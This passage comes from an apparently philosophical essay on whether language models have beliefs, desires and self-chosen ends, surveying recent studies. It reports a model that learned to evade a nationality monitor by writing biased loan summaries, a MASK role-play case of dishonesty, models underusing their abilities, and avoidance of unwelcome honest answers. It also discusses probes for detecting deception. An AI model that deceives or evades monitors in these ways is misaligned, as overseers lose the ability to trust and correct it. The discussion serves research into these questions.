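The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Together, α and β set the threshold, the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. β also determines how sharply the model's choices change around that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20 per cent. The formula then gives these chances of saying yes:

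| Degree of belief that the patient is ill | Chance of yes if β = 1 | Chance of yes if β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 4% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 63% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 99.6% |

A model with β = 1 chooses correctly more often than not but still makes many wrong choices, while a model with β = 4 nearly follows a rule. An observer who sees a model accept a bet that wins 4 points but decline one that wins 2 would guess that its degree of belief that the patient is sick is between 20 and 33 per cent. The observer would then expect the model to screen the patient if missing a sick patient is nine times as bad as screening a healthy one.

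Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each question from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred the degree of belief from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred it from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. For the most capable models, the predictions were good in all three subjects. When a model gave different answers to the same question about two cases, the predictions ranked the two cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Their squared error was also 60 to 90 per cent lower than that of always predicting the model's average answer to the question. Weaker models were much less predictable.

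To test whether the observer had only learned which answers tend to go together, Smolin and Wilder fitted a shared version of the formula to two of the three kinds of instruction and predicted decisions under the third. They did the same with the three subjects, and then with instructions and subjects together. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly and removed roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the squared error. For weaker models, accuracy dropped considerably. Using two numbers instead of one, or a more flexible formula, did not detectably improve the predictions.

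An observer hardly needs to infer what the best models believe, because their stated probability of disease alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive value of all their other answers combined. Weaker models' stated probabilities were a poorer guide, partly because the wording of a decision affected these models more. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent screening decision. Such a model might put the chance of disease at 30 per cent and still refuse a bet worth taking at anything above 20. Smolin and Wilder don't conclude that it lacks a belief, because its choices still vary with the inferred probability, and a person who dislikes gambling might also refuse the bet. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models.

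These results concern a narrow kind of belief. Every unknown has a yes-or-no answer, and the model decides once, without seeing the consequences or trying again, whereas the coding agent's belief about date formats might guide dozens of edits. Smolin and Wilder also dropped any case in which a model failed to answer all 16 questions in the required format. This left only 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, so its results there describe only how it behaved when it followed the format. Every model also wrote out its reasoning before answering, so it could estimate a probability in words and compare it with the stated threshold. This makes consistent decisions easier to explain, although the estimates still had to agree across 16 separate occasions.

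Another limit matters more for Strasser and Wilby's AI-stance. In 12 of the 13 decisions, the prompt supplied the goal by giving a threshold, costs or payoffs, so the observer had to infer only the belief. This is close to the situation the AI-stance describes, in which a person sets the ends and the machine is rational about the means. The results are good evidence for ascribing beliefs to capable models, but they fit the AI-stance as well as Dennett's intentional stance, and they provide little evidence about whether a model has desires beyond those given in the prompt.

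### Beliefs that change with the context

Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's degree of belief can change as it reasons. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason through each of 30 cases per subject five separate times without giving a number. They then had the models continue from each piece of reasoning five times and give a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. Answers that followed the same reasoning predicted each other better than answers that followed different reasoning, though the latter still had some predictive value.

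This roughly quantifies the puzzle of ChatGPT's two beliefs about Balzac's wedding. Some of what predicts a model's answer comes from training and is common to all its conversations, and some arises within a single conversation. The programmer will therefore predict the agent better from its conclusions in this session than from conclusions about the same receipts in another session.

Prompts can produce larger changes, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. The three Google DeepMind researchers accept Dennett's test for belief and find it useful in everyday work. For example, a programmer may notice that Gemini, Google's language model, thinks her project uses one package manager when it uses another, and can correct this by naming the right one in the prompt. But the researchers doubt that anyone can yet say with confidence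 what a model believes in the cases they care about most, where it may be deceiving people.

One of their examples comes from MASK, a test of honesty in language models. The prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and that only it knows there has been a breach. The President arrives and asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it also described itself, in the style of a novel, snapping to attention and hiding the adrenaline in its veins. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in this situation. When they showed such prompts to several models, the larger and newer ones mostly judged them unlike prompts from real use. When asked to guess the prompt writer's job, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI researcher.

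The model would be expected to give the reassuring answer if it believed the documents were at risk and wanted to hide this, but also if it believed it was writing a scene. These two explanations predict different behavior afterwards. When Smith and colleagues told the model that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always stopped playing the part and said it was Gemini.

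Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival language model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say it wasn't. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so they think the first prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself rather than just giving it an instruction to obey. If so, an observer who had established in one conversation that the model believes it is Gemini would be wrong to conclude that it is lying if it says it is Qwen after being given this prompt in the next.

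The programmer can face the same ambiguity with her project notes. If the notes include the instruction "treat every receipt as American", the agent may believe that the receipts are American, or it may follow the instruction while believing that they are British. Its next edit will be the same either way. A receipt from a shop in Leeds would help distinguish these cases, since an agent that believed the receipts were American would have reason to report something odd.

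Smith and colleagues explain the wider difficulty with what they call the intentional triad of beliefs, desires and actions. Anyone who knows two of these can usually work out the third. We can infer what an animal believes from what it does because we are fairly sure what it wants, which in most cases is food, safety or mates. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its beliefs and its desires. Smolin and Wilder avoided this problem by stating the goal in the prompt. The coding agent's explicit task helps in a similar way. Smith and colleagues also note that agents take actions that may contradict their words, which a model that only converses cannot do.

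### How consistent are models' preferences?

A desire helps an observer predict choices only if it stays reasonably stable from one choice to the next. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and reported that more capable models made choices that fitted a single ranking better. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) were not convinced, because a ranking that fits a fixed set of choices is easy to find. They asked whether the ranking would carry over to altered versions of the same outcomes.

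They took 100 of the outcomes and used seven versions of each, from the least to the most desirable. Models chose between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model that prefers an outcome to an alternative should also prefer an improved version of that outcome, so it should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. On average across 16 model configurations, this held for only 59.5 per cent of the comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 80.1 per cent when it could reason before answering. The models could tell which versions were better, since they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time when they compared two versions directly.

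The test is so strict that a model fails it by choosing the fourth version in 50 per cent of trials and the fifth in 48. Ajayi and colleagues therefore also tested whether a version's place in the order helped to predict choices they had set aside. On a measure where guessing scores 50 per cent and perfect ranking scores 100, their predictions scored 91.8, compared with 66.4 when they shuffled the order of the versions. Preferences can therefore be useful for prediction without being fully coherent, as Dennett's soft line would lead us to expect. Models were far more consistent about saving lives and species than about religion or personal freedom, the subjects on which people disagree most in their writing.

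Researchers don't agree on whether capability makes preferences more coherent. Within the GPT-5.4 family, Ajayi and colleagues found that the middle-sized model was more consistent than the largest, and that letting a model reason mattered more than its size. Reasoning raised the smallest model's consistency from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent, above that of the largest model without reasoning. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead measured how often a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Among their 20 models, the more capable ones formed fewer such cycles.

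Cycles in a model's choices need not be random errors. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) compared repeated choices by seven open-weight models. One task used dilemmas about a runaway car, in which the model had to choose which of two people to sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete. A model that applied a single ranking with random errors should choose the athlete over the old woman at least as reliably as it made either of the other choices. Chawla and colleagues found violations of this kind in nearly all their combinations of models and tasks, including when they kept the wording and the order of the options fixed.

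Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several rankings, each consistent in itself, and draw on a different one each time. Similarly, a majority of voters may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even though each voter has a consistent ranking. Allowing for several rankings often improved predictions. The number needed varied widely. For the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B's choices fitted one ranking, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's needed the equivalent of almost five. Some models needed several rankings even for their answers about which of two US cities has more people, where there is only one correct ranking. Chawla and colleagues claim that models behave as if they had several rankings, but do not claim to have identified a mechanism. If they are right, an observer who ascribes one set of preferences to a model may be describing an average that no single reply reflects.

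### Preferences that fail to motivate

In most of these tests, the choice had no consequences, but Wang and colleagues made their models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. They chose the shorter one more often when the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, and this difference was larger in more capable models. In another, models chose which of two questions to answer. When the questions were otherwise similar, the odds were about 6 to 1 against models choosing the one to which an honest answer would be unwelcome.

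The models also strongly preferred what Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions. The researchers created these by letting models write about anything they liked, then making up questions that would call for similar texts. The preference is real in that it predicts choices, but the models may have been choosing the questions whose answers they were already most disposed to write, and it is unclear whether that amounts to wanting leisure. Several models also tended to choose an option because of its position in the prompt, so Wang and colleagues had to correct for this before estimating any preferences.

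A desire normally gives someone a reason to act, as well as settling which options they choose. A woman who wants a charity to receive money, and believes it will if she wins an essay competition, has a reason to write a better essay. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models behave this way. They first had seven models choose between two outcomes at a time, such as policies or numbers of lives saved in different countries. A ranking fitted to some of these choices predicted the others with 94.4 per cent accuracy.

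They then gave each model a writing or translation task, framed as a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its text won. That outcome was near the top of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in the other. A panel of language models compared the two texts without being told which version had produced each. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would detect the difference.

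| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the resulting text |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The chance to fund a preferred outcome made no reliable difference for any model on any task. The rankings therefore predicted what the models chose but not how hard they worked. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, although harmful outcomes did affect the quality of the texts. A defender of the intentional stance could also point out that a conscientious human translator would translate equally well whichever charity stood to gain. In that case, however, something like professional duty explains the translator's conduct, and the ranking of charities does not help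 us predict it.

For the programmer, the model's grasp of her preferences matters more than its own preferences about world affairs, and this grasp can also be inconsistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models read a person's description of what they wanted and then estimate that person's preferences as numbers, such as how much they would pay for a particular flight, apartment or hotel. No single set of preferences could reproduce the numbers, and the inconsistencies were large. Someone who takes the AI-stance assumes that the machine works towards her ends, but a machine that is good at finding means can still have only a patchy idea of those ends.

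### Effort, and two kinds of failure

Even when the goal is clear, a model may not do all it can to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated a model's ability from its use of that ability:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres, and the model's skill at measuring blocks should allow it to reach 18. If its towers average 17.4 centimetres, it has gained 2.4 of the 3 centimetres that its skill should add, so its goal-directedness is 0.8. A model that measures badly would still score 1 if it made full use of the skill it had.

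In the spring of 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models on simulated tasks like this one. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading contained an error. Most failed to make full use of their abilities, and they took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Current models are far more capable, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiment shows how a prediction based on rationality can fail even if the observer is right about the model's goal and abilities. Everitt and colleagues suggest that training may have given models other aims that compete with the stated one, such as keeping their answers short.

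The intentional stance can still predict a model's mistakes if they are systematic. An agent that believes all the receipts are American will misread every British date in the same way, but one that misfiles a different receipt each time it runs is much harder to predict from any belief or goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of models' error is of each kind. They ran models on each question at least 30 times and divided the error into bias, the part that stays the same from run to run, and variance, the part that changes. They define error-incoherence as the variance divided by the total error.

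Suppose two agents take the same ten tests many times, and each fails one test in ten on average. One agent always fails the same test, so all of its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. The other passes each test in 90 per cent of its runs. Its average error on each test is 0.1, of which 0.01 (0.1 squared) is bias and 0.09 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. Their overall success rates are identical, but only the first agent's past failures are much help in predicting what it will do next time.

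Hägele and colleagues tested 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on scientific and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but it also held between shorter and longer attempts at the same question, even though both succeeded about equally often. The effect of model size was mixed. In one model family, the larger models' mistakes were more systematic on easy questions but tended to be more erratic on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems' failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, the intentional stance will predict an agent's successes on long tasks better than its failures.

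The newest models still fail erratically, even on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. For each of the 18 models, the share of families it could get right was between 7.6 and 80.1 percentage points higher than the share it got right reliably.

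Under the intentional stance, we expect a system that has the information and the ability to give the right answer, and for the best models this is nearly always correct on a single try. The expectation is less reliable when a job depends on many such answers. If an agent reads each date correctly 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it has only about a 54 per cent chance of reading twenty dates without a mistake. Kelly and colleagues chose their starting questions partly because a failure on them looks absurd in so capable a system. According to Stich, such alien mistakes make it hard to say what someone believes. Everyday work should produce fewer of these mistakes, however, because the study used questions that at least one of five earlier models had answered wrongly. Of the wrong answers, 73 per cent involved vision, so a failure to read a blurred receipt should surprise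 the programmer less than a failure of logic.

### What the stance has to beat

All these predictions need to be compared with a baseline, the simplest being a base rate, such as a model's usual answer to a question. Smolin and Wilder's inferred beliefs easily outperformed this baseline for capable models. Ajayi and colleagues used a harder one, because their shuffled baseline still reflected which of the 30 unrelated outcomes were usually popular, but the true order of the versions outperformed it too. Ascribing beliefs adds little on very easy questions, because anyone who knows how many mugs are steaming can predict a good model's answer by assuming it will be correct.

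The design stance is a more serious rival. Using it, we might predict a model's output by asking what a helpful reply would contain. But as Frankish argued, from the design stance we can predict only that a reply will suit the question. To predict the answer about a kidney patient, we have to ask what a good doctor would conclude from the profile and which bets the doctor would then accept, which means reasoning about the doctor's beliefs and goals. Precise predictions from the design stance therefore often depend on the intentional stance.

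The design stance predicts better where models depart from what a rational agent with their apparent desires would do. Someone who thinks of a model as continuing its prompt would expect a better essay after the words "world-class essayist" than after "skilled essayist". They would not expect the sponsor's choice of cause to matter much, since essays on a topic are not usually better when the prize money goes to one country instead of another. They could also predict worse work for harmful causes, because developers train models not to help with harm. Zhou and Ackerman's findings match these predictions, including the result that is hard to reconcile with ascribing real desires to the models. But Wang and colleagues point out that developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks, so someone who knew the purpose of that training would not have expected an aversion to them. None of these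 experiments had observers forecast the same new cases from both stances, so they don't show which stance predicts better overall.

Looking inside the model might eventually work better than both. Researchers are trying to detect dishonesty with probes, small programs like the one that read the Othello board from a model's internal activity. But as Smith and colleagues point out, checking such a probe requires examples that we already know to be honest or deceptive, and so far we can identify these only by working out what the model believes and intends. A pattern in a system's behaviour also need not correspond to any single state inside it. A chess program that searches through possible moves might often uncover an attack from one piece by moving another out of its way. An opponent could learn to expect this even if nothing in the program represents that kind of attack. *A Behavioural and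 Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of how an agent behaves when its surroundings or goals change with probes of its internal representations.

Internal evidence matters more when we want to explain behaviour as well as predict it. We can correctly predict an action from an ascribed belief but be wrong about its cause, as with the agent that edits whichever function an error message mentions.

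Smith and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a language model that Farquhar and colleagues trained in 2025 to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read the summaries and decided who should get a loan. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. We could predict this by saying that it wants them turned down and believes that the monitor would penalise it for mentioning their nationality. But it may just have learned to write more critically about some nationalities, and Smith and colleagues think this more likely because the training was so narrow.

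Telling the model that no monitor will read its summaries could help separate these explanations. If it was hiding its reasons, it should start to mention nationality, whereas a habit should continue unchanged. However, this works only if the model believes the message. A model that was hiding its reasons may keep hiding them if it takes the message for a test or part of a story.

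## Whether a machine must choose its own ends

In most of the tests that support ascribing beliefs to language models, researchers told the model what to aim for. People often choose their own ends, and Strasser and Wilby treat this difference as decisive. Their AI-stance, which treats a machine as rational about means but not ends, rests on the claim that no machine can choose its own ends without artificial general intelligence (AGI).

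### Means, ends and the Watson remark

Strasser and Wilby take the distinction between instrumental and reflective rationality from the philosopher David Schmidtz. Suppose the programmer is sorting her receipts because she wants to do her own tax return. She reasons instrumentally when she asks whether file dates are good enough for the blurred receipts, or whether an agent could write the code. She reasons reflectively when she asks whether doing her own taxes is worth the weekends it takes, a question that nothing she could learn about sorting methods would settle. She might compare it with learning the cello and decide to pay an accountant.

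Most ends are also means to something else. A person might want her receipts in order so that she can file her tax return, and want to file it to avoid a fine. An end is final if someone wants it for its own sake. A system could revise any number of intermediate ends without ever reconsidering a final one.

Strasser and Wilby quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on two traditions in AI research to show that machines do not choose their ends. In one, a program receives a goal and uses logic to work out a plan. In the other, it picks the actions that do best on a function that scores outcomes. In both, Russell says, the objective is "specified exogenously", meaning from outside the machine.

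Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig seems to contradict this. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes its remark that AI systems "create and pursue goals". The two statements are compatible if the goals a system creates are means to an objective that somebody else gave it. Strasser and Wilby's paper needs the same reading to be consistent, because it begins by saying that some learning systems adapt their goals to experience and later calls machines "completely silent" about ends.

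Russell's description also needs to be qualified for language models. Developers choose what to reward in training, but they don't directly choose what the trained model will aim at. Everitt and colleagues, for example, suspected that training had given models an aim of keeping answers short, which competed with the task. If so, neither the developers nor the model chose that aim. An end that a machine's makers did not intend is therefore not enough to show that the machine chose it.

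Strasser and Wilby also rely on a remark by Dennett about Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Dennett wrote that Watson, unlike ordinary people, lacked practical reason, or intelligence that pursues "diverse and shifting and self-generated ends". He added that if it ever took full part in giving and evaluating reasons, it would "cease to be merely a tool and become a colleague".

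Dennett's remark is about what separates Watson from a person. He did not deny that beliefs and desires help in predicting Watson, and he had long counted a chess computer as an intentional system although its ends never change. He also mentions self-generated ends and reason-giving together, but a system can have one without the other. The coding agent can discuss the reasons for its edits, but the programmer chose the job. It has moved some way towards being a colleague in giving reasons, but hardly at all towards having ends of its own.

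### The frame problem

Strasser and Wilby argue that reflective rationality would require AGI, which they think is unlikely to come soon, "if at all". One reason they give is the frame problem, which they don't explain.

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969, when they were trying to make programs reason in logic about the results of actions. One rule can state that moving a file changes its location, but it does not follow that the file's contents stay the same or that other files stay where they are. The programmers have to add a rule for each thing the action does not change, and since any action leaves nearly everything unchanged, the rules soon become unmanageable.

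Philosophers use the name "frame problem" for the broader problem of how a system can find what is relevant to a decision without going through everything it knows. Dennett illustrated this in 1984 with a story about three robots. The first learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon and explodes. The robot knew where the bomb was but had not worked out that moving the wagon would move the bomb too. The designers then build a robot that works out the consequences of its actions. Its bomb explodes just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but its bomb explodes while it is still identifying thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore.

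The frame problem can't explain why a machine would be fully rational about means but unable to reflect on its ends. It might prevent such reflection, because nobody could list all the relevant facts in advance. Whether the programmer should do her own taxes, for example, could depend on her health, the price of accountants or something a friend said last week. But Dennett's robots never had to reflect on an end. Their goal was always to get the battery, and they failed to find a means of doing so. If the frame problem kept machines from weighing ends, it would also keep them from the full rationality about means that someone taking the AI-stance attributes to them.

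Current agents have also weakened the argument. Nobody gave the coding agent a rule that a receipt's country affects the order of day and month. It learned from its training which considerations usually matter for which problems. This avoids McCarthy and Hayes's problem without solving it, because the agent doesn't derive the results of its actions from a list of axioms. It can still overlook something important, as it would if it deleted the original scans to save space. Such lapses suggest that finding what is relevant is a skill that machines have to some degree and can improve.

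### What agents now do on their own

Strasser and Wilby made their forecast about AGI in 2022. Since then, the evaluation organisation METR has begun to measure AI models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours in January 2026, and that she guessed it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a newer model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she thought her guess was much too low. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' capabilities were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

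The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 12 hours could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

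Everyday work is harder than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google report about AI on their own internal work. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Models also do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The newest models' designs were still "borderline above the bar", an improvement on those of a year earlier, which were clearly below it.

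We can learn a good deal about how an agent chooses means from a horizon of a day's work, because over that time it has to divide the job into parts, decide what to do first and change its plan when something fails. But METR chose the job, so the horizon isn't evidence that the agent can choose its own ends.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested judgement separately from coding. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and they measured the last two. Each model worked on eight problems in AI development, such as selecting training data. It described its experiments in words, and a separate coding agent ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours of computing. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time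 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37.

In one variation, the models came closer to choosing their own ends. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and told the models only that their work would receive a score. The two models they tried became roughly half as efficient, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. In almost every run, the models built their own tests to measure progress, and the stronger one often assembled them from public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test contained. The models had to decide for themselves what would count as an improvement, but they did so to raise a score that somebody else had set.

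Opus 5.5 and another model, Fable 5.1, refused to work on one of the eight problems. Jaffe and Sherburn reasonably treated this as missing data, but it also bears on the AI-stance, because refusing a job is a response to the user's ends. The most likely explanation is that the models' developers had trained them to refuse certain requests. In that case, the developers' end overrode the user's, and both came from outside the machine.

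AI companies now say that their models lead research, but a model can lead a project in this sense when somebody else chose its purpose. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes tracking how much of AI development is done by AI. The company estimated that its model Claude led about 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude itself did the rating, using some 15,000 tasks drawn from the company's records. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, "led" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. People were involved in all the work that Anthropic measured.

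*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested how well AI agents pick research problems by comparing more than 90,000 of their proposals with what human researchers in the same areas pursued. The agents fell well short of the human communities, and had more trouble finding the concrete approaches that people went on to take than the general directions. Even an agent that matched the human choices perfectly would not clearly be choosing its own ends, because it would be picking problems that other people consider worthwhile after someone had asked it for proposals.

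The evidence therefore shows agents choosing subgoals, often well and over long stretches of work, but not choosing final ends. Experiments of this kind could hardly show that, because each begins by giving the system a task, and almost anything the system does afterwards can count as a means to completing it. To look for final ends, researchers would have to watch what an agent does when nobody has asked it for anything, or see whether it abandons an assigned goal for reasons that don't come from its instructions or training.

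### How near is AGI?

Forecasters in late 2026 disagree widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. He writes that a naive extrapolation would put AI that fully drives its own improvement less than a year away. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own results into an existing forecast, the AI Futures Model, its median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They also call this a naive extrapolation, and note that the new date could be too early if skill at picking problems improves more slowly than what they measured.

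The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. Naam's figures partly support such views, because the length of the tasks that models complete on OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly between June and October than the faster forecasts imply.

If Erdil is right, Strasser and Wilby's forecast could still prove correct, but it needs better support than the frame problem. The forecast also depends on what counts as AGI, which List describes as artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human intelligence across many tasks. He reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig expect people to look back on the most advanced models of 2024 as the first true examples of AGI.

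Definitions of this kind cover only what a system can do, not where its goals come from. A system could match people at proving theorems, running a business and writing novels, all for ends that people had set. So even if reflective rationality requires AGI, AGI could arrive without it. Strasser and Wilby's reason for a separate stance would then still apply after AGI arrives, although they present AGI as the point at which the intentional stance becomes justified.

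Reflecting on ends may also not require the full range of adult abilities. An eight-year-old can decide that football no longer matters to her and take up chess. Strasser and Wilby could reply that a child's intelligence is already general, though immature. In that case the requirement is flexibility across many subjects, and current agents have much more of it than machines had in 2022.

### Does explanation need self-chosen ends?

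To predict a system's behaviour from its goals, we need to know what the goals are, but not whether the system chose them. For example, someone who knows the addresses on a courier's parcels can predict her next turn, even though a dispatcher chose the addresses. Self-chosen goals can even make prediction harder, because an observer then has to foresee when they will change.

The same holds for explanation. On Davidson's account, the courier turned left for a reason if a desire and a belief made sense of the turn and caused it in the right way. Her desire to reach the next address can do this whether she formed it herself or adopted it from the dispatcher. Strasser and Wilby could object that she chose one relevant end, since she took the job for the wages and could resign. That is true, but it is not part of the explanation of the left turn.

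People don't choose all their ends either. Nobody decides to want food or to dislike pain. Evolution gave us these desires, much as training gives a machine its aims. Unlike the machine that Strasser and Wilby describe, though, a person can question such desires, and may fast for a week because something else matters more. This ability is a good reason to treat someone as a full-fledged agent, but a creature doesn't need it for us to explain its behaviour by belief and desire. We can explain a cat's behaviour, for example, by saying that it wants to be let in.

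### Norms of a system's own

A more basic objection is that a system with only borrowed goals isn't an agent at all. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, argue that genuine agents meet three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system itself maintains the boundary between it and its surroundings, so that no observer has to draw one.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings, and does not merely undergo the interaction. A diver and someone who falls off a cliff drop through the air in the same way, but the diver brought the drop about.
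- **Normativity:** the system regulates the interaction by a norm of its own, which it can meet or fail to meet. Planets can't fail to obey the laws of nature.

They apply the conditions to simple cases, of which only the bacterium meets all three.

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell |
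| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten kept warm by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bacterium's norm comes from its precarious existence. Its chemical processes run down unless they keep renewing one another, so some conditions are good or bad for the bacterium itself, whatever an observer thinks of them. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as by optimising a fixed function. Metabolism is their main example, but they don't require it. They allow for agents that are not alive, and suggest that a robot might one day have to sustain its own habits or the coherence of its behaviour.

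The coding agent arguably meets the condition of asymmetry, since it decides which files to open and when to run a test, but it does badly on the other two conditions. Engineers keep its servers running, and nothing it does for the programmer helps to maintain it. If a test fails, the agent has fallen short of the programmer's standard, but the failure doesn't affect whether it keeps running. An agent that had to earn the money for its own computing, and shut down when the money ran out, would come closer to having a norm of its own.

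But an agent can have a norm of its own without choosing its ends. The bacterium's ends come from its own organisation, yet it has no reflective rationality, because it never considers whether food is worth pursuing. "Self-generated", Dennett's word for what Watson lacked, could describe either ends like the bacterium's or chosen ones. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore don't support Strasser and Wilby's premise.

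They do offer a reason to distrust Dennett's method. In their view, attributing norms to a system from its behaviour alone is much less reliable than studying the organisation that produces the behaviour. The programmer may predict the agent perfectly by saying that it wants the tests to pass, even if she is the one who wants this.

### When an explanation is indispensable

List thinks Dennett's definition of an intentional system makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the stance's success in explaining a system as evidence that the system really is an agent, and thinks this evidence is strongest where we cannot do without the stance. Similarly, a driving licence indicates that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to. He compares the inference with our reason for believing in gravity, which is that assuming it explains so much.

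List's test is stricter than Dennett's. He would view a system as a choice-making agent only if doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than any alternative. The chess computer fails because we can describe it equally well as a rule that takes each position to the next. A system passes if it is so complex that explanations without beliefs and goals are no longer practical. The origin of its goals doesn't affect whether it passes, because List defines a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved, or a ranking of such states.

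List considers the objection that many AI systems do nothing until someone prompts them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm concludes from this that we should see such machines as partners in collaborations that people start, supervise and manage. List replies that an agent can be dormant, like a hibernating animal, and still be an agent when it is active. He imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for months and responds to threats that nobody had defined in advance. He thinks the drone shows initiative, which he considers a matter of degree, but somebody else still gave it its mission.

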